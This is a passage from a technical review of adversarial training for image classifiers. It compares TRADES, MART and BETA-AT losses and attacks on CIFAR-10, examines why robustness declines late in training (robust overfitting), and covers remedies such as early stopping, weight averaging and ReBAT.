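$$\mathrm{CE}(p(x), y) + \beta \max_{\delta \in S} \mathrm{KL}\left(p(x) \,\|\, p(x+\delta)\right)$$

$p(x)$ is the network's class probabilities and CE is cross-entropy. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. A larger $\beta$ favours robustness over accuracy on unaltered images.

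The attack maximises the divergence, so it searches for the alteration that most changes the network's prediction, without using the correct label. It has to start from slight random noise because the divergence is at its minimum at the unaltered image, where its gradient is zero. The training loss is the cross-entropy on the *unaltered* image plus $\beta$ times the divergence.

The value of $\beta$ affects only the training loss, because the attack follows the sign of the gradient, and multiplying the function by a positive number doesn't change that sign. When Zhang and colleagues varied $\beta$ on CIFAR-10, they therefore changed the outer minimisation and kept the attack procedure fixed. They trained a ResNet-18 with 10 attack steps and tested it with 20.

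| $\beta$ | Unaltered images | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

They recommend values from 1 to 10. Raising the value from 1 to 5 increases accuracy under attack by six points but lowers accuracy on unaltered images by about five. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, replacing a good one-step attack with multi-step PGD increased accuracy under attack by 2.7 points, although they measured it with the stricter AutoAttack.

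### MART

MART, short for misclassification-aware adversarial training, puts more weight on images that the network gets wrong, or nearly wrong, before any attack. Wang, Zou and colleagues proposed it in 2020. *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) gives its training loss as

$$\mathrm{BCE}(p(x+\delta), y) + \beta \left(1 - p_y(x)\right) \mathrm{KL}\left(p(x) \,\|\, p(x+\delta)\right)$$

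where $p_y(x)$ is the probability of the correct class on the unaltered image and $\beta$ is usually 5 or 6. BCE is a "boosted" cross-entropy. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020), which introduced friendly adversarial training, breaks it into two terms:

$$-\log p_y(x+\delta) - \log\left(1 - \max_{k \ne y} p_k(x+\delta)\right)$$

The first is the ordinary cross-entropy, and the second penalises probability on the strongest wrong class.

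Suppose a network gives three classes, the first of which is correct, probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on an unaltered image and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 on the altered one. The standard loss is $-\log 0.4$, or 0.92. The divergence between the two sets of probabilities is 0.21, so with $\beta = 6$ the TRADES loss is 0.36 + 1.25 = 1.61. The MART loss is 1.98, the sum of 0.92 + 0.69 for the boosted cross-entropy and 0.3 × 1.25 for the weighted divergence. The factor of 0.3 is one minus the correct class's probability on the unaltered image, so it would be 0.8 if that probability were 0.2.

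*Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting* (2022) reports that MART's attack maximises ordinary cross-entropy, so its inner maximisation is the same as in standard adversarial training.

| Method | Attack objective | Training loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Cross-entropy on the altered image | The same |
| TRADES | Divergence between the two predictions | Cross-entropy on the unaltered image, plus the divergence |
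| MART | Cross-entropy on the altered image | Boosted cross-entropy on the altered image, plus a weighted divergence |

### Do they beat standard training?

In 2019 TRADES looked like a large improvement. Zhang and colleagues reported 56.61% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD, compared with 47.04% for Mądry and colleagues' network. TRADES also had a lower boundary error, 28% instead of 40%, but its natural error was about two points higher.

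Much of that lead seems to have come from the choice of checkpoint. Robustness tends to peak and then decline during adversarial training. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) took the most robust checkpoint from standard PGD training. Its robust accuracy was 57.7%, about a point better than the published TRADES result, and they concluded that standard training performs just as well as TRADES. They chose the checkpoint by its test-set score, which slightly favours their result, but a validation set gave nearly the same curve.

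Gowal and colleagues disagreed. They applied the same validation-based early stopping to standard adversarial training, TRADES and MART, then tested all three with their stronger mix of attacks.

| Method | Unaltered | Robust | Unaltered, extra images | Robust, extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.85% | 50.80% | 90.93% | 58.41% |
| TRADES | 82.74% | 51.91% | 88.36% | 59.45% |
| MART | 80.51% | 51.93% | 90.45% | 58.25% |

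TRADES leads standard training by 1.11 points without extra images and by 1.04 with them. The lead is more than four times the standard deviation between repeated runs of standard training, so it is probably real. But it is small. Without extra images, standard training with a 20% larger $\epsilon$ nearly closed it. MART's lead over standard training disappears with extra images.

AutoAttack scores for the older networks suggest that both sides were partly right. *MMARD* uses a teacher network with 84.92% accuracy on unaltered images and 56.61% under PGD. Both figures exactly match those of the TRADES network of Zhang and colleagues, so it is almost certainly the same network. It scores 53.08% under AutoAttack, slightly below the 53.42% listed on the AutoAttack leaderboard for the standard network of Rice and colleagues. But the standard network is twice as wide, and wider networks are usually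 more robust, so TRADES would probably be ahead at equal width.

The size of the lead varies a good deal with the network and dataset. In each comparison below, both methods use their best checkpoint.

| Comparison | Network and data | Test | TRADES minus standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Mix of strong attacks | +1.11 |
| *MMARD* | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | +3.40 |
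| *MMARD* | MobileNet-V2, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | +0.85 |
| *MMARD* | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | AutoAttack | +2.15 |
| *MMARD* | MobileNet-V2, CIFAR-100 | AutoAttack | −0.55 |
| Robey and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Auto-PGD | −1.02 |

Weak tests can exaggerate such leads, and adding more steps doesn't necessarily fix this. Going from 20 to 1,000 PGD steps lowered the TRADES network's accuracy only from 56.61% to 56.43%, while AutoAttack, which uses several different objectives, lowered it by another three points. MART is more prone to this problem. A very large network that Gowal and colleagues trained with MART and extra images scored 71.08% under PGD-20 but 60.63% under their stronger attacks. They attribute such drops to moderate gradient masking.

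### Crossing two losses with three attack objectives

Because TRADES changes both halves, its lead over standard training doesn't show which change helps. Gowal and colleagues separated them by combining the standard and TRADES losses with three attack objectives: cross-entropy, the divergence, and a margin. The margin is the score of the strongest wrong class minus the score of the correct class, so it is positive when the network is wrong. These are the robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 without extra images, with row and column means added:

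| Training loss | Cross-entropy attack | Divergence attack | Margin attack | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50.80% | 48.53% | 48.79% | 49.37% |
| TRADES | 52.76% | 51.91% | 51.28% | 51.98% |
| Mean | 51.78% | 50.22% | 50.04% | |

And these are the results with 500,000 extra images:

| Training loss | Cross-entropy attack | Divergence attack | Margin attack | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
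| Standard | 58.41% | 56.89% | 55.18% | 56.83% |
| TRADES | 58.98% | 59.45% | 57.82% | 58.75% |
| Mean | 58.70% | 58.17% | 56.50% | |

Without extra images, mean robustness varies by 2.6 points between the best and worst training losses, and by 1.7 points between the best and worst attack objectives. With extra images, these differences are 1.9 and 2.2 points, so the attack objective has the larger effect.

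The evidence for this reversal is weak. With extra images, the two effects differ by only 0.27 points, and chance would produce a difference of about 0.3 if every cell varies as much as repeated runs of standard training do. The comparison also covers three attack objectives but only two losses, and the gap between best and worst tends to widen with more options. Measuring each factor's share of the variance across the six cells reduces this problem. By that measure, the loss accounts for 71% of the variance without extra images and the attack objective for 26%. With extra images, the loss accounts for 46% and the attack objective for 43%.

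The reversal also disappears if the margin objective is excluded. The choice of loss then changes robustness by 2.7 points in the first table and 1.6 in the second, while the choice of attack objective changes it by 1.6 and 0.5. A designer who already avoids the margin objective therefore has more to gain from the choice of loss in both settings.

The TRADES loss beats the standard loss in all six pairings, by 0.6 to 3.4 points. Cross-entropy is the best attack objective in three of the four rows, but with extra images the divergence works better for the TRADES loss.

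The tables also show that, without extra images, the 1.11-point lead of TRADES over standard training comes entirely from its training loss, and its divergence attack reduces that lead. Switching to the TRADES loss first raises robustness by 1.96 points, and then switching to the divergence attack lowers it by 0.85. In the opposite order, the attack change lowers it by 2.27 points and the loss change raises it by 3.38. With extra images, the attack change still lowers robustness by 1.52 points under the standard loss, but raises it by 0.47 under the TRADES loss.

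The divergence attack may suit the standard loss so badly because it pushes the prediction away from the network's prediction for the unaltered image. If that original prediction was wrong, the attack may push the new one towards the correct class, and the network then trains on an easier image. This would fit the network's 88.21% accuracy on unaltered images, the highest of the six without extra data.

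Danskin's theorem gives a reason to use the same function for the attack and the training loss, because it applies to the alteration that maximises the loss being minimised. Training with the TRADES loss and a cross-entropy attack doesn't meet this condition, yet it produced the most robust network when no extra images were used. With extra images, the version that used the same function for both did slightly better.

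### The case for different objectives

Robey and colleagues argue that the attacker and the defender should optimise different functions. The goal of training is to reduce classification error, which is 1 if the network is wrong and 0 if it is right. Training replaces this with a smooth function such as cross-entropy which, suitably scaled, is never smaller than the error. Minimising this upper bound works for the defender, because a low enough bound forces the error down, but raising it doesn't necessarily raise the error, so it can fail for the attacker. Standard adversarial training is a zero-sum game, in which one function measures both the attacker's gain and the defender's loss, and they propose a non-zero-sum version.

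An attack that maximises cross-entropy can fail even when an available alteration would fool the network. For example, an attack might have two ways to alter an image that has ten possible classes. After the first alteration, the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one wrong class 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each, so it still classifies the image correctly. After the second, it gives the correct class 0.49 and one wrong class 0.51, so it misclassifies the image. The attack picks the first alteration because its cross-entropy is 2.21, compared with 0.71 for the second.

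They show that this can happen even with a linear classifier and a perfect search. The classifier gives an input $(x_1, x_2)$ the scores $-x_2$, $-x_1$ and $x_1$ for three classes, and the input $(0, -1)$ belongs to the first class. The attacker may move the input up to 0.8 in straight-line distance.

| Attack objective | New input | Scores | Cross-entropy | Network fooled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
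| Cross-entropy | (0, −0.2) | 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.97 | No |
| Margin | (0.57, −0.43) | 0.43, −0.57, 0.57 | 0.92 | Yes |

Cross-entropy compares the correct class with all the wrong ones together, whereas a successful attack needs only one wrong class to overtake it.

The flaw arises only in some cases. With two classes, cross-entropy depends only on the gap between the scores, so both objectives lead to the same alteration. With ten classes, a cross-entropy above 2.30 means the correct class has less than a tenth of the probability, so another class must be ahead. Below 0.69, the correct class has more than half the probability, so the network is right. Maximising cross-entropy can therefore make the attacker miss a successful alteration only if the loss it reaches is between those values. The flaw also depends on the shape of the perturbation set. If the attacker in the linear example could change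 each coordinate independently by up to 0.8, as in the infinity-norm box, both objectives would lead to an alteration that fools the network.

### BETA

Robey and colleagues turned the argument into an attack called BETA, for "best targeted attack", and a training method called BETA-AT. For an image with correct class $y$, let $f_j$ be the network's score for class $j$. One training iteration works as follows:

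1. For each wrong class $j$, take $T$ gradient steps that raise the gap $f_j(x+\delta_j) - f_y(x+\delta_j)$, keeping $\delta_j$ inside the perturbation set.
2. Compare the final gaps and keep the alteration with the largest one.
3. Update the weights to lower the ordinary cross-entropy on that altered image.

If the largest possible gap is positive, the alteration fools the network, and if it is negative, no adversarial example exists for that image. This guarantee requires finding the true maximum, which gradient steps may miss, as in PGD. BETA-AT keeps the standard training loss and changes only the attack, while MART does the reverse. BETA-AT also takes a lot of computation because it runs a separate search for each of the nine wrong classes in CIFAR-10.

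They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each method and used early stopping to pick the best checkpoint.

| Training method | Attack gradient steps per image | Unaltered | PGD-40 | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 10 | 83.71% | 45.91% | 44.36% |
| TRADES | 10 | 81.64% | 47.76% | 43.34% |
| MART | 10 | 78.80% | 48.41% | 45.00% |
| BETA-AT, $T=5$ | 45 | 87.02% | 43.94% | 41.44% |
| BETA-AT, $T=10$ | 90 | 85.37% | 45.22% | 44.32% |
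| BETA-AT, $T=20$ | 180 | 82.11% | 49.20% | 45.27% |

With ten steps per class, BETA-AT is as robust as PGD-10 under Auto-PGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD in AutoAttack. It is also 1.66 points more accurate on unaltered images. With 20 steps per class, it is 0.91 points more robust than PGD-10 but uses 18 times as many attack steps. So even if cross-entropy is the wrong objective for the attacker, using it lowers robustness only slightly at the best checkpoint. BETA-AT's advantage is clearer at the end of training because its robustness barely declines.

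BETA does better as a test of robustness. On nine of the most robust published CIFAR-10 models, its accuracy estimates were within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack's, and it ran about five times as fast. A version of Auto-PGD that, like BETA, targets individual wrong classes matched or slightly beat BETA on every model with the same number of steps, so targeting each class probably explains much of BETA's strength.

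### Why a margin attack can backfire in training

The crossed experiment by Gowal and colleagues seems to contradict the case for using the margin as the attack objective. With the standard training loss, switching the attack from cross-entropy to the margin lowered robust accuracy by 2.0 points, or by 3.2 points with extra images.

The network trained on margin attacks looked most robust under a weaker test, a 40-step PGD attack that also maximised the margin. It scored 54.72% without extra images and 61.53% with them, the highest of the six networks in both cases, but fell to 48.79% and 55.18% under the stronger attacks. That is a drop of about six points, while the network from standard training lost about three. Gowal and colleagues interpret the larger drop as gradient masking. The TRADES loss reduced it to between three and four points.

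The two margin attacks search differently. The one in the crossed experiment runs a single search and pushes towards whichever wrong class currently scores highest. A network might learn to defeat it by keeping a harmless class on top during the search. BETA searches separately for every wrong class, which should make this harder. Training networks with each attack and testing them with AutoAttack would show whether the difference affects robustness.

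The tests of the BETA-AT networks could also have missed some masking, because Robey and colleagues used Auto-PGD rather than the full AutoAttack. The 20-step version beats PGD-10 training by 3.3 points under PGD-40 but by only 0.9 under Auto-PGD. The leads of TRADES and MART shrink too, so the effect isn't specific to the margin objective.

Training losses built on margins can be even more misleading. In *Does simple trump complex?*, Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025) studied two methods that try to increase the distance from each image to the nearest decision boundary, which is another meaning of "margin". The simpler method uses a linear approximation to estimate this distance. The other, DyART, searches for the boundary step by step and computes more accurately how the distance changes with the weights. They trained VGG-16, an older type of image network, on CIFAR-10 and added parts of DyART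 to the simpler method.

The strongest modified version trained first on unaltered images and then with a loss that rises exponentially as the distance shrinks. Its accuracy was 49.26% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy but only 0.13% under AutoAttack. Replacing the linear estimate with the step-by-step search gave at most 5.40% under Auto-PGD and 0% under AutoAttack. Only the complete DyART method kept substantial accuracy under AutoAttack, at 33.24%.

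Brooks and colleagues credit DyART's more accurate weight gradients for the improvement. If they are right, the gain came from using the result of the boundary search properly in the weight update, and searching more carefully didn't help by itself. Their evidence is weak, though, because DyART combines several changes and they didn't add the better gradients alone to the simpler method.

### Distillation with the attack held fixed

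Robust distillation provides a more recent comparison of the two halves. *MMARD* changes the attack objective to the divergence between the student's and teacher's predictions on the altered image, whereas the earlier method RSLAD uses the teacher's prediction on the unaltered image. *MMARD* also adds a term to the training loss that compares how the student's and teacher's predictions shift between the unaltered and altered images. In the ablation described earlier, removing this term lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by only 0.45 points, and going back to RSLAD's attack objective reduced robustness more.

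A second experiment in the same paper suggests that the training loss matters more. It combined the new attack objective with the training losses of three earlier methods, using ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Training loss | Original attack objective | MMARD's attack objective |
|---|---|---|
| IAD | 49.10% | 49.46% |
| ARD | 49.19% | 49.78% |
| RSLAD | 51.49% | 51.71% |
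| MMARD without the extra term | | 52.05% |
| MMARD | | 52.50% |

The new attack objective adds between 0.22 and 0.59 points, and chance could explain some of these small gains. With that objective fixed, the choice of training loss makes a difference of 3.04 points. The ablation replaced only one part of *MMARD*'s loss, whereas this comparison uses entirely different losses, which is probably why they lead to different conclusions. The new objective may also suit *MMARD*'s loss especially well, because both use the teacher's prediction on the altered image. The divergence attack similarly helped the TRADES loss and hurt the standard loss when there were extra images.

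Changing the teacher had a larger effect still. ARD's attack maximises cross-entropy against the correct label, so the teacher influences only the training loss. After 50 epochs of training, ResNet-18 students had these accuracies under AutoAttack:

| Teacher, from smallest to largest | Student trained with ARD |
|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 43.26% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 44.73% |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 40.63% |
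| WideResNet-70-16 | 39.25% |

The students differ by up to 5.5 points in robustness, even though the attack algorithm and objective were the same throughout. The largest teacher was the most robust of the four but produced the least robust student. *MMARD* attributes this to the capacity gap between teacher and student. These students trained for 50 epochs, while the paper's main experiments ran for 300, so some of the spread may reflect how quickly the students learn from each teacher rather than how robust they would eventually become.

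## Why does robustness decline late in training, and which half can prevent it?

Ordinary image classifiers can usually train long after they fit the training set without getting worse on test images, but adversarially trained networks do get worse. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with PGD-10 for 200 epochs. They divided the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, by ten after epoch 100 and again after epoch 150. Test accuracy under PGD-10 rose to 56.8% just after the first drop, then declined to 48.6% by the end of training, while accuracy on attacked training images kept rising. They called this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried.

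| Dataset | $\epsilon$ | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The ImageNet figures are the least reliable, because Rice and colleagues continued training a published network whose earlier schedule they didn't know, and its accuracy varied widely between epochs.

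On CIFAR-10, only robustness declined, while accuracy on unaltered images rose by half a point between the best checkpoint and the last. Robust overfitting also differs from catastrophic overfitting, in which the network fails against a stronger attack even on the training images. A network that overfits robustly resists PGD on the training images and fails only on test images. One-step training that avoids collapse still overfits in this way, and so does TRADES, so a weak training attack can't be the whole explanation.

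### The role of the learning rate

Because the decline began right after the first learning-rate drop, Rice and colleagues tried four smoother schedules, including linear and cosine decreases. Robustness still declined under all of them, and none reached as high a peak as the schedule with sudden drops.

A short schedule can end before robustness starts to decline. With one-step training and a learning rate that rose and then fell over 50 epochs, the final network reached 46.8% accuracy under attack, about the same as the 46.3% reached by the best checkpoint of a 200-epoch run. Training for more epochs brought the decline back.

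On SVHN, robustness started to fall before the first drop in the learning rate. Training began at a rate of 0.01, which the CIFAR-10 runs reached only after their first drop. Rice and colleagues suggested that this rate was already below the threshold at which overfitting starts. If so, a low learning rate causes the decline, rather than a sudden drop in the rate, although the threshold could differ between datasets.

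### Early stopping and other remedies

The simplest remedy is early stopping. Rice and colleagues chose the checkpoint using 1,000 held-out CIFAR-10 images and compared the result with standard remedies for ordinary overfitting. All runs used a pre-activation ResNet-18. The second early-stopping figure is for the chosen checkpoint.

| Remedy | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 53.3% | 53.1% |
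| Penalty on absolute weights | 51.4% | 47.0% |
| Weight decay (penalty on squared weights) | 53.6% | 44.8% or 48.6% |
| Cutout (blanking out a patch of each image) | 53.3% | 51.2% |
| Mixup (blending pairs of images and their labels) | 53.7% | 50.9% |
| 500,000 extra images | 59.8% | 52.9% |

The paper gives two different final figures for weight decay, both well below the figure for early stopping. Strong penalties removed the gap between training and test accuracy, but only because they made the network fit both sets badly.

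Extra images were the only remedy that clearly improved on early stopping, and only when combined with it. The seven-point gap in the last row is mostly noise, since test accuracy varied by almost ten points between late epochs without a clear downward trend. Doubling the width of the Wide ResNet raised its best accuracy from 56.8% to 58.2% and its final accuracy from 48.6% to 51.2%, but did not stop the decline.

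### Weight averaging

Early stopping depends on catching a brief peak. Weight averaging makes the timing less critical. After every update, it moves the averaged weights $\theta'$ slightly towards the trained weights $\theta$:

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1 - \tau)\,\theta$$

Here $\tau$ is slightly below 1, and training continues from $\theta$. Weights from $k$ updates ago make up a share $(1-\tau)\tau^k$ of the average, so with $\tau = 0.999$ about half of it comes from the last 693 updates, or just under two epochs of CIFAR-10 in batches of 128.

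Gowal and colleagues measured a gain of 1.41 points from weight averaging, which shrank to 0.73 when they added extra images. Without those images, averaging helped slightly more than switching to TRADES, and it needs no extra passes through the network. Ordinary training peaked in robustness shortly after the second learning-rate drop and then declined, whereas the averaged weights stayed near their best for about 25 epochs. With averaging, choosing a checkpoint a few epochs too early or too late therefore loses little robustness.

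However, averaging does not prevent the decline, because an average over only a few epochs eventually follows the weights as they change. In *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs and tested it with AutoAttack. Averaging raised accuracy at the best checkpoint from 47.51% to 49.89%, much less than the six-point difference between the two PGD rows of the FastAT Benchmark. By the end of training, accuracy had fallen to 43.83% with averaging and 42.31% without.

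### The balance account

Wang, Li and colleagues explain robust overfitting as a loss of balance between the attack and the weight update. A high learning rate keeps the update from fitting fine detail, so the attack still succeeds on many training images and robustness stays roughly level. At a low rate, the update can fit the altered images one by one, and the attack is too weak to prevent it.

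The explanation of why this hurts test images relies on non-robust features, which are patterns that help to predict a class but that a small alteration can add or remove. For example:

1. The attack adds faint dog-like patterns to a training photograph of a cat, and the network classifies it as a dog.
2. After the learning-rate drop, the network learns to classify this altered photograph as a cat. It has now learned that some dog-like patterns indicate a cat.
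3. At test time, an attacker can make the network mistake a dog for a cat by adding more of those dog-like patterns. Such patterns are easy to find when starting from a picture of a dog.

The most direct evidence comes from experiments that vary the learning rate. Robustness did not decline, even over 1,000 epochs, when the learning rate was never dropped. When Wang, Li and colleagues moved the drop to different epochs, the decline moved with it. They also took attacked training images that the network misclassified at epoch 60 and tested later versions of the network on them. The later versions classified fewer than 25% of these images correctly if the learning rate had stayed constant, but most of them correctly if it had dropped.

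If training teaches the network that dog-like patterns mean "cat", then more cat-to-dog errors in training should lead to more dog-to-cat errors in testing. Across class pairs, the correlation between these opposite errors grew after the learning-rate drop and stayed close to zero without one. Another experiment tested whether the alterations carry patterns of the wrong class by training a network on misclassified altered images relabelled with the wrong classes. This network was over 55% accurate on ordinary, correctly labelled test images, compared with about 10% for training on random labels.

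If this account is right, a very strong attack should also reduce overfitting, because the update could no longer fit the altered images. Wang, Li and colleagues varied the training $\epsilon$ from 0 to 20/255 and the number of steps from 0 to 25. The decline in robustness grew until $\epsilon$ reached about 10/255, then shrank.

The learning-rate experiments convincingly show that a low rate starts the decline on CIFAR-10. They are weaker evidence for the swapped patterns, because a lower rate would help a network memorise almost anything about its training images.

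### Rival explanations

In *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) blame the decline on training images whose loss stays small even after the attack. When they removed these images from training, the decline disappeared. Removing images with a large loss at epoch 100 did not prevent it. Most of the harmful images had come to have a small loss after the learning-rate drop. This fits the balance account well, because a small loss means that the attack no longer works on that image. But removing images that the network already fits also stops it from fitting them more closely, so removal may prevent the decline even if the small loss after the attack isn't what causes it.

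Dong and colleagues earlier attributed the decline to images with a *large* loss, which the network has to memorise. This is consistent with a theoretical model in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026), in which adding hard training examples steadily lowers robust accuracy. The large-loss and small-loss explanations could both be right if the harmful images start with a large loss and end with a small one. Yu and colleagues' experiment removing large-loss images is evidence against this, unless images of middling difficulty cause most of the decline.

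Another possibility is that the attacked images become harder to learn from. Tian and Mao (2023), in *On robust overfitting*, saved checkpoints during PGD training and used each one to attack every training and test image. For each checkpoint, they trained a new network on the attacked training images, without further attacks, and tested it on the attacked test images. On CIFAR-10, the test error rose from 3.6% for the 80th checkpoint to 23.89% for the 120th. Robust overfitting began over the same period. On MNIST, the error stayed low and robustness did not decline.

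Tian and Mao found that late in training the alterations get smaller but point in more varied directions, which probably makes them harder to learn from. The attack algorithm stayed the same, so this change must have come from the weights. Raising the weight decay, a setting in the outer minimisation, reduced both the overfitting and the new network's error. The result is hard to attribute to one half, because each attack supplies the images for the next weight update, which then affects later attacks.

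More recently, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) proposed in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* that once the training loss is low, the network reduces it further by relying less on features that several classes share, even though these features help on test images. Wheels, for example, help a network tell cars and trucks from animals. But they also raise the "truck" score of a picture of a car, and training with standard labels penalises any probability on the wrong class.

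To test this, they measured how much each internal feature contributed to each class's score and added up the positive similarities between classes. The total rose from 16.7 at epoch 10 to 25.6 at the most robust checkpoint, then fell to 9.0 by the end. Robust accuracy likewise rose from 36.9% to 47.8%, then fell to 42.5%. When the network learned from another network's soft labels, which penalise shared features less, the total changed little after the peak. This would explain why soft labels reduce robust overfitting.

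The measure may only reflect the loss of robustness, though. It also fell to 2.1 after a catastrophic collapse, whose main cause appears to be different. Wei and colleagues also prove, for a simple linear model, that training drops shared features once $\epsilon$ exceeds a certain value, even though those features help under attack. That model averages over the whole data distribution, which amounts to having unlimited data, so it can't explain why extra images reduced the decline in Rice and colleagues' experiments.

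Work from 2026 mostly supports some form of memorisation as the explanation. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) tracked test images on which a network resisted attacks at its peak robustness but not at the end of training. The network still classified the unaltered images correctly, so it had kept the features that identify the class and lost only the margin that protected the images from attack. The paper attributes this loss to memorised noise in the training images. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) shows that, in a theoretical model, such memorisation does no harm if the number of training images times the square of the signal-to-noise ratio is large enough. Halving the ratio therefore requires four times as many images. Experiments on small synthetic datasets matched this condition. The condition also fits the benefit of extra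 images, but neither paper establishes exactly what networks memorise from real photographs.

### Preventing the decline from either side

If the balance explanation is right, either a weaker weight update or a stronger attack should reduce the decline. Wang, Li and colleagues tried both, using weight averaging throughout. First they kept the attack fixed and made the learning-rate drop smaller. The following tables all report accuracy on CIFAR-10, and robust accuracy is measured with AutoAttack.

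| Learning rate divided by | Unaltered images, best checkpoint | Robust, best checkpoint | Robust, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83.50% | 49.89% | 43.83% |
| 4 | 83.05% | 50.38% | 46.95% |
| 1.5 | 81.90% | 50.81% | 50.58% |
| 1.3 | 81.17% | 50.80% | 50.75% |

Dividing the learning rate by 1.3 instead of 10 removed the decline almost completely and raised peak robustness by nearly a point, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 2.3 points. Changing only the shape of the schedule helped much less. Cosine and linear schedules that still reached very low rates peaked at 50.59% and 50.67% but ended below 45%.

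For the other side of the comparison, they kept the tenfold drop and strengthened the attack after it:

| Training $\epsilon$ and steps after the drop | Unaltered images, best checkpoint | Robust, best checkpoint | Robust, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255, 10 steps | 83.50% | 49.89% | 43.83% |
| 10/255, 12 steps | 80.66% | 50.89% | 46.13% |
| 12/255, 15 steps | 78.17% | 50.99% | 47.66% |
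| 16/255, 20 steps | 69.51% | 49.58% | 48.53% |

A stronger attack also reduces the decline, but less efficiently. With $\epsilon$ at 16/255, the decline shrinks to about one point, but accuracy on unaltered images drops by 14 points. On this evidence, changing the outer minimisation is the better way to prevent robust overfitting. The attack experiment also provides little evidence about search quality, because $\epsilon$ and the number of steps rose together, and the extra steps mainly let the attack cross a larger box of allowed perturbations.

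Wang, Li and colleagues then combined a small learning-rate drop with a new training loss in a method called ReBAT. Let $p_\theta$ be the class probabilities from the current weights and $p_{\theta'}$ those from the averaged weights. The loss on an altered image is

$$\mathrm{CE}(p_\theta(x+\delta), y) + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\left(p_\theta(x+\delta) \,\|\, p_{\theta'}(x+\delta)\right)$$

The second term keeps the current network's predictions close to those of the averaged network, which makes it harder to memorise individual images. Even with the tenfold drop, this loss raised final accuracy from 43.83% to 48.98%. The full method stayed robust to the end of training, and each epoch took about 3% longer than in standard training. On a Wide ResNet it finished at 54.80%, compared with 45.87% for standard training. Adversarial weight perturbation, another change to the weight update, also nearly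 removed the decline in the paper's tests.

A version called ReBAT++ also raises the training $\epsilon$ to 10/255 after the drop. Together with the earlier runs, it makes it possible to vary both sides at once. Each cell gives accuracy at the best checkpoint, then at the end of training.

| Outer procedure | $\epsilon$ stays at 8/255 | $\epsilon$ rises to 10/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight averaging, tenfold drop | 49.89%, then 43.83% | 50.89%, then 46.13% |
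| ReBAT | 51.13%, then 51.22% | 51.49%, then 51.39% |

At the end of training, the stronger attack raises robustness by 2.30 points with the tenfold learning-rate drop but by only 0.17 with ReBAT, whose smaller drop and new loss have already stopped the overfitting and left the attack almost nothing to correct. The benefit of ReBAT also shrinks, from 7.39 points to 5.26, when the attack is stronger. The size of each half's effect therefore depends on the other half, so one experiment can't measure it for every setup.

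The ranking of the two halves also depends on when training stops. At the end of training, the outer change adds more than three times as much to the top-left cell as the attack change does. With early stopping, the outer change adds 1.24 points and the attack change adds 1.00, too close to rank with any confidence. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because ReBAT++ used a slightly larger learning-rate drop than ReBAT, dividing by 1.7 instead of 1.5.

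None of these runs tests whether a more thorough search at the same $\epsilon$ would prevent the decline. Testing this would require keeping $\epsilon$ at 8/255 and adding attack steps after the learning-rate drop. Gowal and colleagues saw no significant benefit from more than ten steps, but they used early stopping, which would have hidden most of any effect of extra steps on the decline.

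## How much do the optimiser and other update choices change robustness?

Changing the update rule while keeping the attack and training loss fixed can change robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about six percentage points. Most of that difference is between poor settings and the usual good one, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum and a weight decay of 0.0005. (Momentum adds a fading sum of past gradients to each step.) More elaborate update rules have beaten ordinary SGD by roughly one to three points, partly because the baselines were badly tuned.

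### Why the outer problem is harder than ordinary training

Dabouei and colleagues, who had found larger and more variable weight gradients in adversarial training than in ordinary training, also measured how their size and variance depend on the training $\epsilon$, averaging over all epochs:

| Training $\epsilon$ | 0 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 | 10/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gradient norm | 4.25 | 5.10 | 6.09 | 7.73 | 10.04 | 14.21 |
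| Gradient variance | 118.1 | 118.7 | 121.8 | 141.7 | 185.2 | 253.5 |

Each update averages the gradients of the images in a batch. When these gradients differ, the average suits only some of the images, and the convergence bounds for SGD with momentum get worse in proportion to the variance. Between ordinary training and adversarial training at 8/255, the size of the gradients changes much more than their spread. The average norm more than doubles, while the variance rises by 57%, which increases the standard deviation by only a quarter.

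Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, traced another difficulty to the maximisation itself. Let $L_\epsilon(\theta)$ be the worst-case loss averaged over the training images. If the ordinary loss has gradients that change at a limited rate, then for any two sets of weights

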